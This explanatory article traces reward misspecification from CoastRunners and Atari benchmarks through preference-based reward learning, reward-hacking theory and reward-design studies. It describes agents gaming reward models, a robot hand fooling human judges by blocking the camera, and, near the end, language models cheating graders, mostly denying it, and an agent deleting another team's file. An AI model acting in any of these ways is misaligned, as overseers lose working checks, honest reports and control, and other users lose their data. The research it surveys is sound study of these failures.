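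Matching the tester's score is therefore no longer very difficult for an agent with unlimited practice. Researchers have responded partly by limiting practice. A popular version of the benchmark, Atari 100k, allows an agent 100,000 actions in each game. At four frames per action, that is a little under two hours of play, about what the tester had. A score of 100% on this version means that the agent learned roughly as fast as one adult, although the adult already knew what objects such as ladders and keys were for.

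In 2025 and 2026, researchers have used Atari mainly to compare learning methods. The 2025 paper on DreamerV3 used it as one of many sets of tasks, and *TopoExplore* used two of its games in July 2026. *TopoExplore* ran without sticky actions and used information from the console's memory, so its results can show whether one exploration method beats another under those conditions, but they are not comparable with human records or SABER scores.

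## Replacing the score with human or machine judgement

An agent can learn from a person who watches it play instead of from the score. OpenAI suggested this in December 2016 as a remedy for its agent's behaviour in CoastRunners, and six months later researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that needs only a few hours of a person's time. The person repeatedly watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the reward model's output.

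### From comparisons to rewards

The reward model gives each moment of play a number. R(A) is the sum of these numbers over clip A, and R(B) is the sum over clip B. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the agent shoots an invader in clip A and does nothing useful in clip B, and the reward model gives the clips totals of 2 and 1. The predicted chance that the person picks A is e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), which is 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's actual choice more probable, and the adjustment is larger if the person picks B than if they pick A. Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent.

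Many such choices together place the clips on a scale. If people prefer A to B three times out of four, the best-fitting difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they prefer B to a third clip, C, equally often, A is about 2.2 above C, and the formula predicts that people would pick A over C 90 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Chess ratings work in a similar way.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) repeatedly had people compare new clips of the agent's play, and updated the reward model while the agent was still learning. The researchers chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

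### Five hours of judgement

Christiano and colleagues used the seven Atari games from DeepMind's 2013 paper. Contractors played each game for five minutes and then compared 5,500 pairs of 1.7-second clips. This took about five hours per game, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The clips covered less than 1 percent of the agent's play. The researchers blacked out the score, along with the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider. They also hid the signals for lost lives and game over, which can reveal the goal.

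For comparison, other agents were trained on labels from a program that always chose the video clip with more points, and others directly on the clipped score. With 3,300 of the program's labels, agents matched or came close to the score-trained agents in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, they came close more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they improved but never reached the score-trained agents' level.

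Human labels usually worked about as well as the program's labels or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The exception was Enduro, a driving game in which an agent that acts at random seldom passes another car, so the score-trained agent learned little. The contractors tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, so the agent trained on their judgements had something to learn from sooner, and it outscored the score-trained agent. This was a single run, and the advantage depended on the learning algorithm, since DeepMind's original agent had already learned Enduro about equally well from the score.

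The researchers also trained an agent to stay level with other traffic in Enduro, a game whose score rewards overtaking. They compared about 1,300 pairs of clips themselves, preferring those in which the car stayed level. The agent learned to do this for much of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted the behavior.

In a test on Pong, the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early clips showed a beginner's play, and the reward model captured only part of what earned points. Human error wasn't the cause, because the labels in this test came from the program.

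### Adding demonstrations

People can compare only clips of what the agent has done, and in Montezuma's Revenge an untrained agent almost never reaches the key, so hardly any clips show something good happening. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues therefore first had the agent imitate a few games played by an expert (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, 2018). They then trained it with a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons per game. In some runs, they also automatically labelled the expert's clips as better than the agent's early ones.

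With only about 1,000 comparisons, this method beat pure imitation in seven of nine games. Agents without demonstrations made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, a detective game. The table compares the agents trained on 6,800 comparisons and the automatic labels with agents that had the same demonstrations but trained on the game's own rewards.

| Game | Learned reward | Game's reward | Expert's average |
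|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

The agent trained on the learned reward did better in only two games, but it was at a disadvantage. The other agents received the game's reward at every step, while the comparisons used to learn the reward covered less than 1 percent of play.

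The Seaquest agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air. The researchers had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, and the agent could make up for the penalty by spending the extra time shooting. Surfacing with rescued divers is worth far more than shooting an enemy, but comparisons don't convey the sizes of rewards well. A person or program gives the same label when choosing 100 points over 10 as when choosing 11 over 10. The reward model can learn the difference only indirectly, from other comparisons that happen to involve rewards in between. Clipping also loses information about the sizes of rewards, and does so more directly.

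### Stuck on the ladder

Ibarz and colleagues then stopped updating the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse, even though starting with a good reward model should have made training easier. Their predicted reward rose during training while their game score collapsed.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent climbed a ladder on the way to the key and stayed at the top. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and when it did jump, it sometimes missed him.

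If the reward model keeps learning, this kind of behaviour tends to be corrected. As the agent spends more time on the ladder, annotators compare more clips of it there. They prefer clips in which the agent gets the key, so the predicted reward for the ladder falls. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score during ordinary training, but the exploits lasted only when they had stopped the feedback. However, someone has to keep providing that feedback, and *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) criticises the 2017 method for needing thousands of labels and constant supervision during training.

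*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) explains the ladder as a confusion between reward and value. The reward of a position is what the agent earns there, while its value also includes what the agent can expect to earn afterwards. The top of the ladder has no reward but a high value, because the key is close.

A small example shows how much damage an error in the reward model can do. Suppose the agent gains 100 points for taking a key, loses 1 point for each step on the ladder, and needs 98 steps to get back to the ladder after taking a key. A full cycle takes 100 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives 5 points for each step on the ladder. The cycle then appears to earn 105 points, or 1.05 per step, while staying on the ladder appears to earn 5 per step. The agent therefore stays on the ladder and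 loses a point every step, which is the worst possible result.

An error of this kind is dangerous when the agent can't return to the real reward often and can easily stay in, or return to, a position that is valuable only as a step towards it. Marklund and colleagues treat the key in Montezuma's Revenge as the end of the game. The real level has four keys, but the agent can stay on the ladder for far longer than it can keep collecting keys.

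Comparisons encourage the confusion between reward and value because people look ahead. Someone who sees one clip end at the top of a ladder and another at the bottom will probably prefer the first, even though neither earned any points. The formula assumes that this choice depends only on rewards inside the clips, so the reward model has to assign a reward to climbing the ladder to fit the choice. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals the value plus a constant in a simple case with unlimited data, where people compare single steps from the same position.

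Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem on shaping implies that a reward for the *change* in value would be harmless. The ladder agent instead received a reward for every moment it stayed at the top.

People looking ahead probably didn't cause this failure, though. Ibarz and colleagues used the reward model from the best of several runs, and they had only one run per game with human labels, so the labels almost certainly came from the program that reads the score. That program doesn't look ahead, but it judges whole clips, and a clip in which the agent takes the key may also show it on the ladder a second earlier. The label doesn't indicate which moment earned the points, so the reward model can learn to reward being on the ladder too. Ibarz and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the learned rewards matched the score less well over short intervals and agents could exploit rewards that came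 at the wrong moment.

Marklund and colleagues treat the Private Eye case as a separate phenomenon. They infer from the missed jumps that the reward model was rewarding the agent for almost catching the suspect. A missed jump may look much like a catch on the screen, but it doesn't lead to one the way the ladder leads to the key. The two cases are harder to tell apart when the agent is just moving about below the window, because it has to be there before it can catch anyone.

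### What the human judges preferred

In Ibarz and colleagues' runs with human labels, the contractors sometimes wanted something other than points. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the agent died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. This sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to let the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

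The instructions may have contributed to this in Breakout. Christiano and colleagues began their guide for that game with hitting the ball with the paddle, and only then mentioned breaking the blocks. Ibarz and colleagues similarly told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

The contractors also seemed to prefer clips that showed the agent exploring in a particular direction. They may have been trying to help, but this produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movements. Between 5 and 10 percent of the human labels were also mistakes, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, where few clips contain a reward.

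An agent can also exploit the limits of what its judges can see. Dharna and colleagues recount how, in the 2017 project, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. An automatic sensor on the object would have prevented this trick, but it might have allowed others.

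### Reading the score off the screen

If the score is visible, a reward model can predict points without learning anything else about the game. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found this in Seaquest. They blurred one part of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the ball's position mattered most, but in Seaquest the score display did.

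The difference arose from when each game updates its on-screen score. Seaquest updates it in the same step as the reward, so the network only had to notice that some pixels had changed, not read the digits. Breakout updates it one step later, so the network had to use the ball. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout predictions stayed accurate, but the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

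An agent trained on the noisy predictions still played fairly well, averaging 540 points in Seaquest without the display, compared with 712 for an agent trained with the display in place. A reward model can therefore rely on the wrong thing and still be useful, and looking at what it relies on doesn't reveal how well an agent trained on it will play.

Michaud and colleagues fitted their reward models directly to the game's rewards, so they didn't show that a model trained on human comparisons would also rely on the score shown on screen. It easily could, because people usually prefer clips in which the score goes up. The agent would then be learning from the score in an experiment meant to show that it could learn without it. Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues had avoided this by blacking out the score. But in one of Ibarz and colleagues' tests, the blacked-out areas in the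 demonstrations differed slightly from those in the agent's own play, and this reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

### A language model as the judge

A language model can make far more comparisons than a contractor. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to compare events in NetHack, which the game often describes in short messages such as "The door opens." Llama 2 did not receive the game screen or choose moves. The researchers gave it half a million pairs of messages, asked which message in each pair suggested more progress, and fitted a reward model to the answers with the same formula.

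They also divided the reward for each message by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the same game. The second occurrence is worth an eighth of the first and the third a twenty-seventh, so even endless repetition earns only about 1.2 times the first reward in total. Without this rule, agents got into endless loops, trying to use armour and weapons that their set of actions didn't let them use.

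Agents trained only on Llama 2's preferences got higher NetHack scores than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The agents trained on the score went down the dungeon quickly to earn points and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Those trained on the preferences killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer.

An agent that perfectly maximised the score would by definition score at least as much as any other, so the advantage must come from easier learning. Llama 2 preferred messages about opening doors and finding hidden passages, which earn no points but often lead to something that does. An agent trained on the score has to learn that connection. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the reward more like a value (an estimate of future reward). The same property kept the Montezuma's Revenge agent on its ladder,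 but here the rewards shrank with repetition, which limited the harm.

The preferences also changed how agents treated the player's pet. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4 percent of games, because killing it earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could kill for points. Agents trained only on the preferences killed it in 33.4 percent of games, though this varied a lot between runs. The lower rate is closer to what most people would want, and it didn't require an explicit rule against killing the pet.

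Llama 2 wasn't an especially careful judge and tended to prefer longer messages. In one published example, it favoured "There is a staircase up here" partly because stairs might lead deeper into the dungeon, although in NetHack this message means that the stairs lead up. Its preferences also depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers asked it to prefer agents that fight, the resulting agents killed 150 percent more monsters, and the reward model began to favour attacking the pet.

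### Hallucinating the Oracle

The researchers also gave agents a harder task, to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. An agent received a reward of 50 for reaching her. Agents trained on this reward alone never succeeded, but with Llama 2's preferences added, they succeeded about 30 percent of the time. (Dharna and colleagues' later account gives 40 percent.)

These agents almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made their characters hallucinate and see monsters as other creatures, chosen at random. They then stood near a monster without attacking it. If the monster happened to look like the Oracle before it killed the agent or the hallucination wore off, the software recorded a success.

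The mistake was in the task's test for success, which checked what appeared on the screen next to the agent and not what was really there. Llama 2 hadn't mistaken a monster for the Oracle. The preferences contributed by making the agent good enough at surviving to find the flaw. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. That accurately describes what happened, but the test was faulty all along, and the weaker agents hadn't been able to exploit it.

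When the researchers changed the test to exclude successes during a hallucination, agents still found the real Oracle, though less often. Rewording the prompt also stopped agents from using the trick, even though the new version meant nearly the same thing and the faulty test was still in place. With that prompt, the agents learned to go down and look for the Oracle. Correcting the test is the better remedy, since nobody could have predicted the effect of the new wording.

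### The score behind the judgement

Most of these experiments still used the game score as the right answer. Ibarz and colleagues took most of their labels from a program that read the score. They explain that Atari's known rewards let them measure results objectively and run more experiments. This makes sense for testing a method, because it is hard to tell whether a reward model has learned the right goal without knowing the goal already.

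But it also means that any disagreement with the score counts as a mistake. Ibarz and colleagues describe the human reward model for Montezuma's Revenge as misaligned partly because the contractors penalised dying. The passive agent was a bad result, but a person who thinks dying is bad play hasn't misunderstood the game.

The score also affected the judges. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to value shooting enemy ships and passing cars, which earn points in the games they were judging. Klissarov and colleagues' standard prompt instructed Llama 2 to prefer agents that "maximize the score in the game", and the messages it judged came from games played by agents trained on the score. When they removed that instruction and the examples that came with it, agents still played well but scored lower. The instruction reappears in the prompts of *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making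 Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) and in one of the two NetHack prompts in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024).

None of these studies included CoastRunners. Labels from a program that reads the score would have taught the boat to circle. Human labels might have prevented this, but might not have if contractors saw only 1.7-second clips and were told to ignore how the agent got into its situation. In the invented version of the game, a circling boat hits targets more often than a racing one, so a short clip from the lagoon would more often show something good happening. Contractors would need either longer clips, to see that the boat was circling, or instructions to prefer progress along the course.

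## What researchers learned about stating objectives, and what they got wrong

OpenAI published the CoastRunners experiment as a warning. The post explains that people often can't state exactly what they want an agent to do, so they use an imperfect proxy that is easy to measure. It adds that this approach often works well. Later researchers tried to find out when it stops working.

### Better agents with worse results

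Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether a proxy becomes less reliable as agents get better at maximising it. They used four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood sugar and the Atari game River Raid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these simulations and paired each with a true reward. They then trained agents on the proxies, mostly varying the size of the neural network, and measured both the proxy and true rewards.

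With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents improved. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, because agents above a certain size behaved differently. In one of the four, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy favoured a high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars join, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road.

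Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it joins, all ten drive at 50 km/h. If it keeps waiting, the other nine drive at 60 and the proxy, average speed, rises to 54. The waiting driver then never arrives, while the other nine each save two minutes on a 10-kilometre journey.

Pan and colleagues found a more reassuring result in River Raid, where they treated the game's score as the true reward and used a proxy that rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so the proxy and the true reward rose together. But in another River Raid task, where the proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

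The researchers wrote all nine proxies to be flawed, so the five failures don't show how often proxies fail in general. More skill can also end an exploit, as it would have in Bank Heist, where circling scored poorly. Extra skill makes things worse only when the unwanted behaviour is the best way to raise the score, as it was in the lagoon.

### When a proxy can't mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe however the agent's policy changed. They call two rewards hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

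J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. One comparison is enough to show that the CoastRunners score is hackable, because circling earns more points than racing but doesn't finish the race.

Their main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy objective gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy while lowering the true value. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner gets one clean room instead of two.

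Even the first proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, so its proxy and true values are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom nine times in ten, so its proxy value is 0.9 and its true value is 1.9. The worse policy therefore scores higher on the proxy. Without randomness, the second policy would always clean the bedroom and the two would tie on the proxy, so even a small chance of skipping the bedroom puts the worse policy ahead.

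Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Expected return is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the agent earns it, so small changes in a policy's probabilities can break any tie between policies. If the agent can use any randomized policy, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. This holds even among only the policies that already do well on the proxy. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, there is always at least one unhackable pair of rewards that differ in substance.

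This standard rules out almost every useful measure. A proxy fails if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the loss is tiny and training would never lead from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition weakens the practical conclusion.

Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), proposed a definition of reward hacking closer to what people usually mean by the term. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

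Under the newer definition, the boat circling in the lagoon is hacking its reward because it races worse than an ordinary player, but a boat that makes detours for extra targets and still races better than that player is not. This result depends on using an ordinary player as the base policy. A boat steered at random would probably never finish either, so by that comparison the circling boat races no worse and isn't hacking its reward.

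### The same reward on a different track

Dharna and colleagues concluded from CoastRunners that researchers have to judge a reward together with its environment. This is easy to check in a toy version of the race from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test problems. A boat moves on a square track of eight tiles, four of them marked with arrows. It loses 1 point with each move and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction.

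A lap takes eight moves and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping off an arrow tile and back onto it takes two moves and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so repeating this four times also earns 4 points in eight moves. The reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the lap. If all eight tiles had arrows, a lap would earn 8 × 3 − 8 = 16 points, more than stepping back and forth for the same number of moves.

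Researchers still use this track. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from ten well-behaved agents, which had to be trained on a separate measure of progress because an agent trained on the game's score finds the exploit by itself.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that people easily write rewards that work in one layout and fail in another. They gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 favoured the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

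One reply is that these people should have rewarded outcomes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) summarises the standard advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A reward for winning favours racing on any track, including one with a lagoon. This is good advice, but an agent that never wins learns nothing from such a reward, and somebody still has to check that the test for winning works in each game. The test for finding the Oracle in NetHack also measured an outcome, and agents passed it without finding her, while their characters were hallucinating.

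*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, such as a new type of terrain, the agent infers what else the designer might have meant and avoids risks.

Game scores are designed for human players. The designers of CoastRunners awarded points for hitting targets to people who would mostly be trying to race. OpenAI used the same points to train an agent that had no reason to race except to earn them.

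### Finding the fault without the score

A score can keep rising during training even when it is the wrong measure. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rise together at first, but then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising. Someone who saw only the proxy would think training was going well throughout.

The failure can still be easy to find. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute could see that it wasn't racing. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in published work on self-driving cars, probably because researchers noticed bad behaviour and adjusted the reward until it stopped. But watching works best when people can recognise the failure at a glance. One of Pan and colleagues' agents, which set social distancing rules for a simulated city, imposed strict rules before the public could see a reason for them, and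 people would take longer to spot that fault than the boat's.

Researchers can also test a reward before training. Knox and colleagues suggest choosing two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way and checking that the better one earns more reward. They compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine published rewards for self-driving cars that they could check, seven gave the crash a higher score.

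They also calculated how much risk each reward would accept. Suppose a reward gives 100 points for arriving, takes away 50 for a crash and gives 0 for staying parked. If p is the chance of arriving, driving and parking are equally good when

100p − 50(1 − p) = 0

so p is one third. The reward favours setting out even if almost two trips in three end in a crash. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The most cautious one would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which it would be unfair to judge by road safety.)

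The same check on CoastRunners would have compared the score for a lap of the course with the score for two minutes in the lagoon. The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to think of the lagoon strategy first. Knox and colleagues' version for trained agents avoids this difficulty by starting with bad behaviour that the agent has actually shown. The researcher changes the behaviour as little as possible to make it acceptable, then calculates both returns. If the bad version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

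### Objectives that came with the game

It is odd that researchers were still proposing these simple checks in 2021. One explanation is that benchmarks came with the reward already defined. A researcher who used the ALE could invent a new learning algorithm, test it on 57 games and publish the results without deciding what an agent should be rewarded for. For Universe, OpenAI considered a game a good candidate if it showed a number on the screen.

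Knox and colleagues observe that writing on reinforcement learning often assumes the reward is "given and fixed". In Sutton and Barto's textbook, they counted four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no measure of performance already exists. Eight groups of driving researchers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed a reward. All eight had used trial and error, which meant they trained an agent, looked at what it did, changed the reward and tried again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts who worked on various tasks, and 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

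In the experiment with food and water, the obvious reward, 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, was enough for any of the available algorithms to learn from. Almost all the participants added to it anyway, and 53 percent ended up with a reward that didn't favour the right behaviour in every layout.

Most of them had ranked the agent's four possible conditions from best to worst and given each a number. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. With these numbers, the best policy is to keep drinking and never eat, even though the ranking looks sensible. The agent adds up rewards over time, and it can collect 0.3 on every step by standing at the water and drinking. The food may be nine steps away, and thirst returns after ten steps on average, so an agent that goes to eat soon has to walk back, losing a point per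 step.

The study used one small task, and most participants were students, so the 53 percent figure may not apply to experienced engineers who have more than an hour. It also shares three authors with Knox and colleagues' work on driving, so the two aren't fully independent. Still, a professional task would usually be harder than this one, and a person makes the same mistake by looking at a target in CoastRunners and asking only whether hitting it is good.

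Neither study attributes the neglect to game benchmarks. Driving researchers had no ready-made score to use, and they didn't treat reward design as its own subject either. Games therefore can't be the whole cause, though they let a large part of the field avoid the question of how to design rewards.

Borrowing the game's score also kept researchers from tuning a reward to suit one algorithm. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 rewards on the food-and-water task and ranked them by how well the resulting agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking bore almost no relation to the old one. A reward tuned by trial and error may therefore suit only the algorithm it was tuned with, which makes comparisons with other algorithms unfair. For much the same reason, Vinyals and colleagues had wanted games designed by outsiders. A fixed score is a good way to compare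 algorithms, but it became a problem when researchers also took it as a statement of what the agent should achieve.

Some later work treats the reward as something to write and test. *HackAtari* (2024) lets researchers replace the reward in Atari games. In its example, Skiing, the score combines the player's time with penalties for missed gates. That is a fair measure of skiing, but the agent receives it only at the end and fails to learn to play. The replacement rewards the agent for each gate it passes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a measure of how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences among behaviors, and warns that the result is unreliable if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. The forum post *Reward Function Design* accompanies a call for a research field of that name.

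### Other ways to play Frostbite

In Frostbite, the player hops across a river on pieces of floating ice. Landing on white ice turns it blue and adds a block to an igloo, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). The player has to avoid birds, crabs and a polar bear, and can catch fish for extra points.

Lake and colleagues, in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), used the game to argue that a score captures only a small part of what people learn when they play. They listed eleven other goals that someone could take up at once, including these:

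- Get the lowest possible score.
- Get as close as possible to 300 points without going over.
- Beat a friend, but only just, to avoid embarrassing them.
- Touch every piece of ice once and only once.
- Teach someone else to play.

A person who understands Frostbite can switch between different goals in the game with little or no practice. DeepMind's 2015 agent would have needed retraining for each goal, because it had learned only which actions led to points. It had also learned slowly, reaching less than 10 percent of a professional tester's score after 924 hours of play in one controlled test, although later versions reached 96 percent. Two researchers who watched expert play for two minutes and practised for 15 to 20 minutes scored about as well as the tester or better.

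The agent earns points for each piece of ice, which helps guide it towards building the igloo. Lake and colleagues thought that people could work out the igloo's purpose without those points.

A reviewer objected that people and the agent weren't attempting the same task, since people start with years of experience and the agent starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines meant to learn like people should face the task that people face. Their reply answers the complaint about speed, but it doesn't show that rewards are the wrong way to state a goal, because a researcher could express most of the goals on the list as a numerical reward. For the 300-point goal, the reward could be the final score if it is 300 or less, and zero otherwise.

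Frostbite is poor evidence against the reward hypothesis but better evidence against treating one fixed number as the task. Atari researchers used "learn to play Frostbite" and "maximise the Frostbite score" interchangeably, and their results would not have shown a difference. Even studies of faulty objectives equated the task with the score, as Pan and colleagues did when they used River Raid's score as the true reward.

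### Whose mistake it was

Knox and colleagues dislike the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they "implicitly and unfairly blame the agent" for correctly maximising a flawed measure. Krakovna and colleagues, who use "specification gaming" in their title, also attribute such behaviour to how the task is stated, not to the learning algorithm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* asks how the agent is supposed to know that stepping back and forth isn't "an equally valid way to get reward". The agent can't know this on the toy track, because stepping back and forth earns 4 points in eight moves, the same as going round the track.

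This defence works for the boat in the lagoon, but less well for an agent that circles in Bank Heist or dies repeatedly on the first level of Road Runner, because those agents also did badly on the measure they were trained on. Researchers who blamed a faulty objective for every apparent loop would miss ordinary failures to learn.

The CoastRunners agent may not have been playing badly. People who compete for records look for loops like the one it found, a practice called leeching, which Twin Galaxies bans but Atari Compendium allows. A player who found the lagoon and timed the targets as precisely as the agent did might be proud of it. Nothing on the screen shows which way of playing is right. The agent's behaviour was a failure because OpenAI had put the game in a benchmark for racing and wanted the agent to race. If the team had wanted the highest score, the experiment would have been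 a success.

The fault seen in the boat game also occurs in more practical work. *OVRL-V2* (2023) describes agents that have to find the place shown in a photograph and stop facing it. An earlier project had rewarded its agents for turning towards the goal, but only within a certain distance of it. Agents were not penalized for turning away outside that distance, so they went in and out of the area to earn the reward repeatedly. The reward had still improved results overall, which helps explain why its designers kept it. However, this example is also a simulation, and Ng, Harada and Russell had explained the fault in 1999. It shows that the mistake is common, but gives little indication of how serious it would be elsewhere.

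### How later accounts changed the boat race

CoastRunners is now a standard example in papers, textbooks and databases, but its details have changed in retelling. It was a browser game, and almost certainly a Flash game. OpenAI ran it in Universe and describes its screenshot as showing a web game. Universe listed Flash games separately from Atari games, and OpenAI mentions training agents on several racing games in the Flash group. In *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games*, Clark explained to web game developers how Universe used their games, and his example was a racing game.

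Dharna and colleagues mistakenly call CoastRunners an Atari game and name it as an example of the games in the ALE. Broadview Press' *Case Study*, which accompanies a textbook on AI and values, says that researchers used Universe to play "an Atari boat racing game". The mistake doesn't change the main lesson, because researchers used the score as the reward on both platforms. But it hides how the score was chosen. Programmers set up the reward for each Atari game by hand, while Universe read scores off the screen automatically, so people had less occasion to ask what the score rewarded.

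Krakovna and colleagues call the points a shaping reward, but the points were the game's own score. A reader of their account would conclude that researchers should design shaping rewards more carefully, and might miss the more basic advice to check the objective itself.

Skalse and colleagues write that the boat collects "powerups", but these were targets that the game gave points for. In most racing games a power-up helps the player win, for example by adding speed, so the word makes it sound as if the agent mistook a means for an end.

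The strangest version is in a preview copy of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 65*, which wrongly describes CoastRunners as "a plane racing game" in which the AI flew around an island. The entry also lists OpenAI as both the developer and the party harmed. OpenAI had called the behaviour harmless and amusing in a video game, so "harm" overstates the surprising result of an experiment.

All these accounts draw the same lesson, which is probably why the errors last. Someone who only needs an example of a bad proxy has no reason to check whether it was an Atari game. But the details matter for deciding what to do differently. Broadview Press asks students whether rewarding completion of the race would have prevented the exploit, and the invented figures for the lagoon showed how much the answer depends on those details.

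### Language models and their graders

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, often on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. A model can then score well by satisfying the grader without doing the task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).

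In more recent tests, models differed widely in how often they cheated. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, ran models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using.

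The space freed resembles a game score in one respect. Like the points in the lagoon, it rises whether or not the agent has done what people wanted. Skalse and colleagues' theorem applies to any such reward, whether it comes from a game or a program that checks code.

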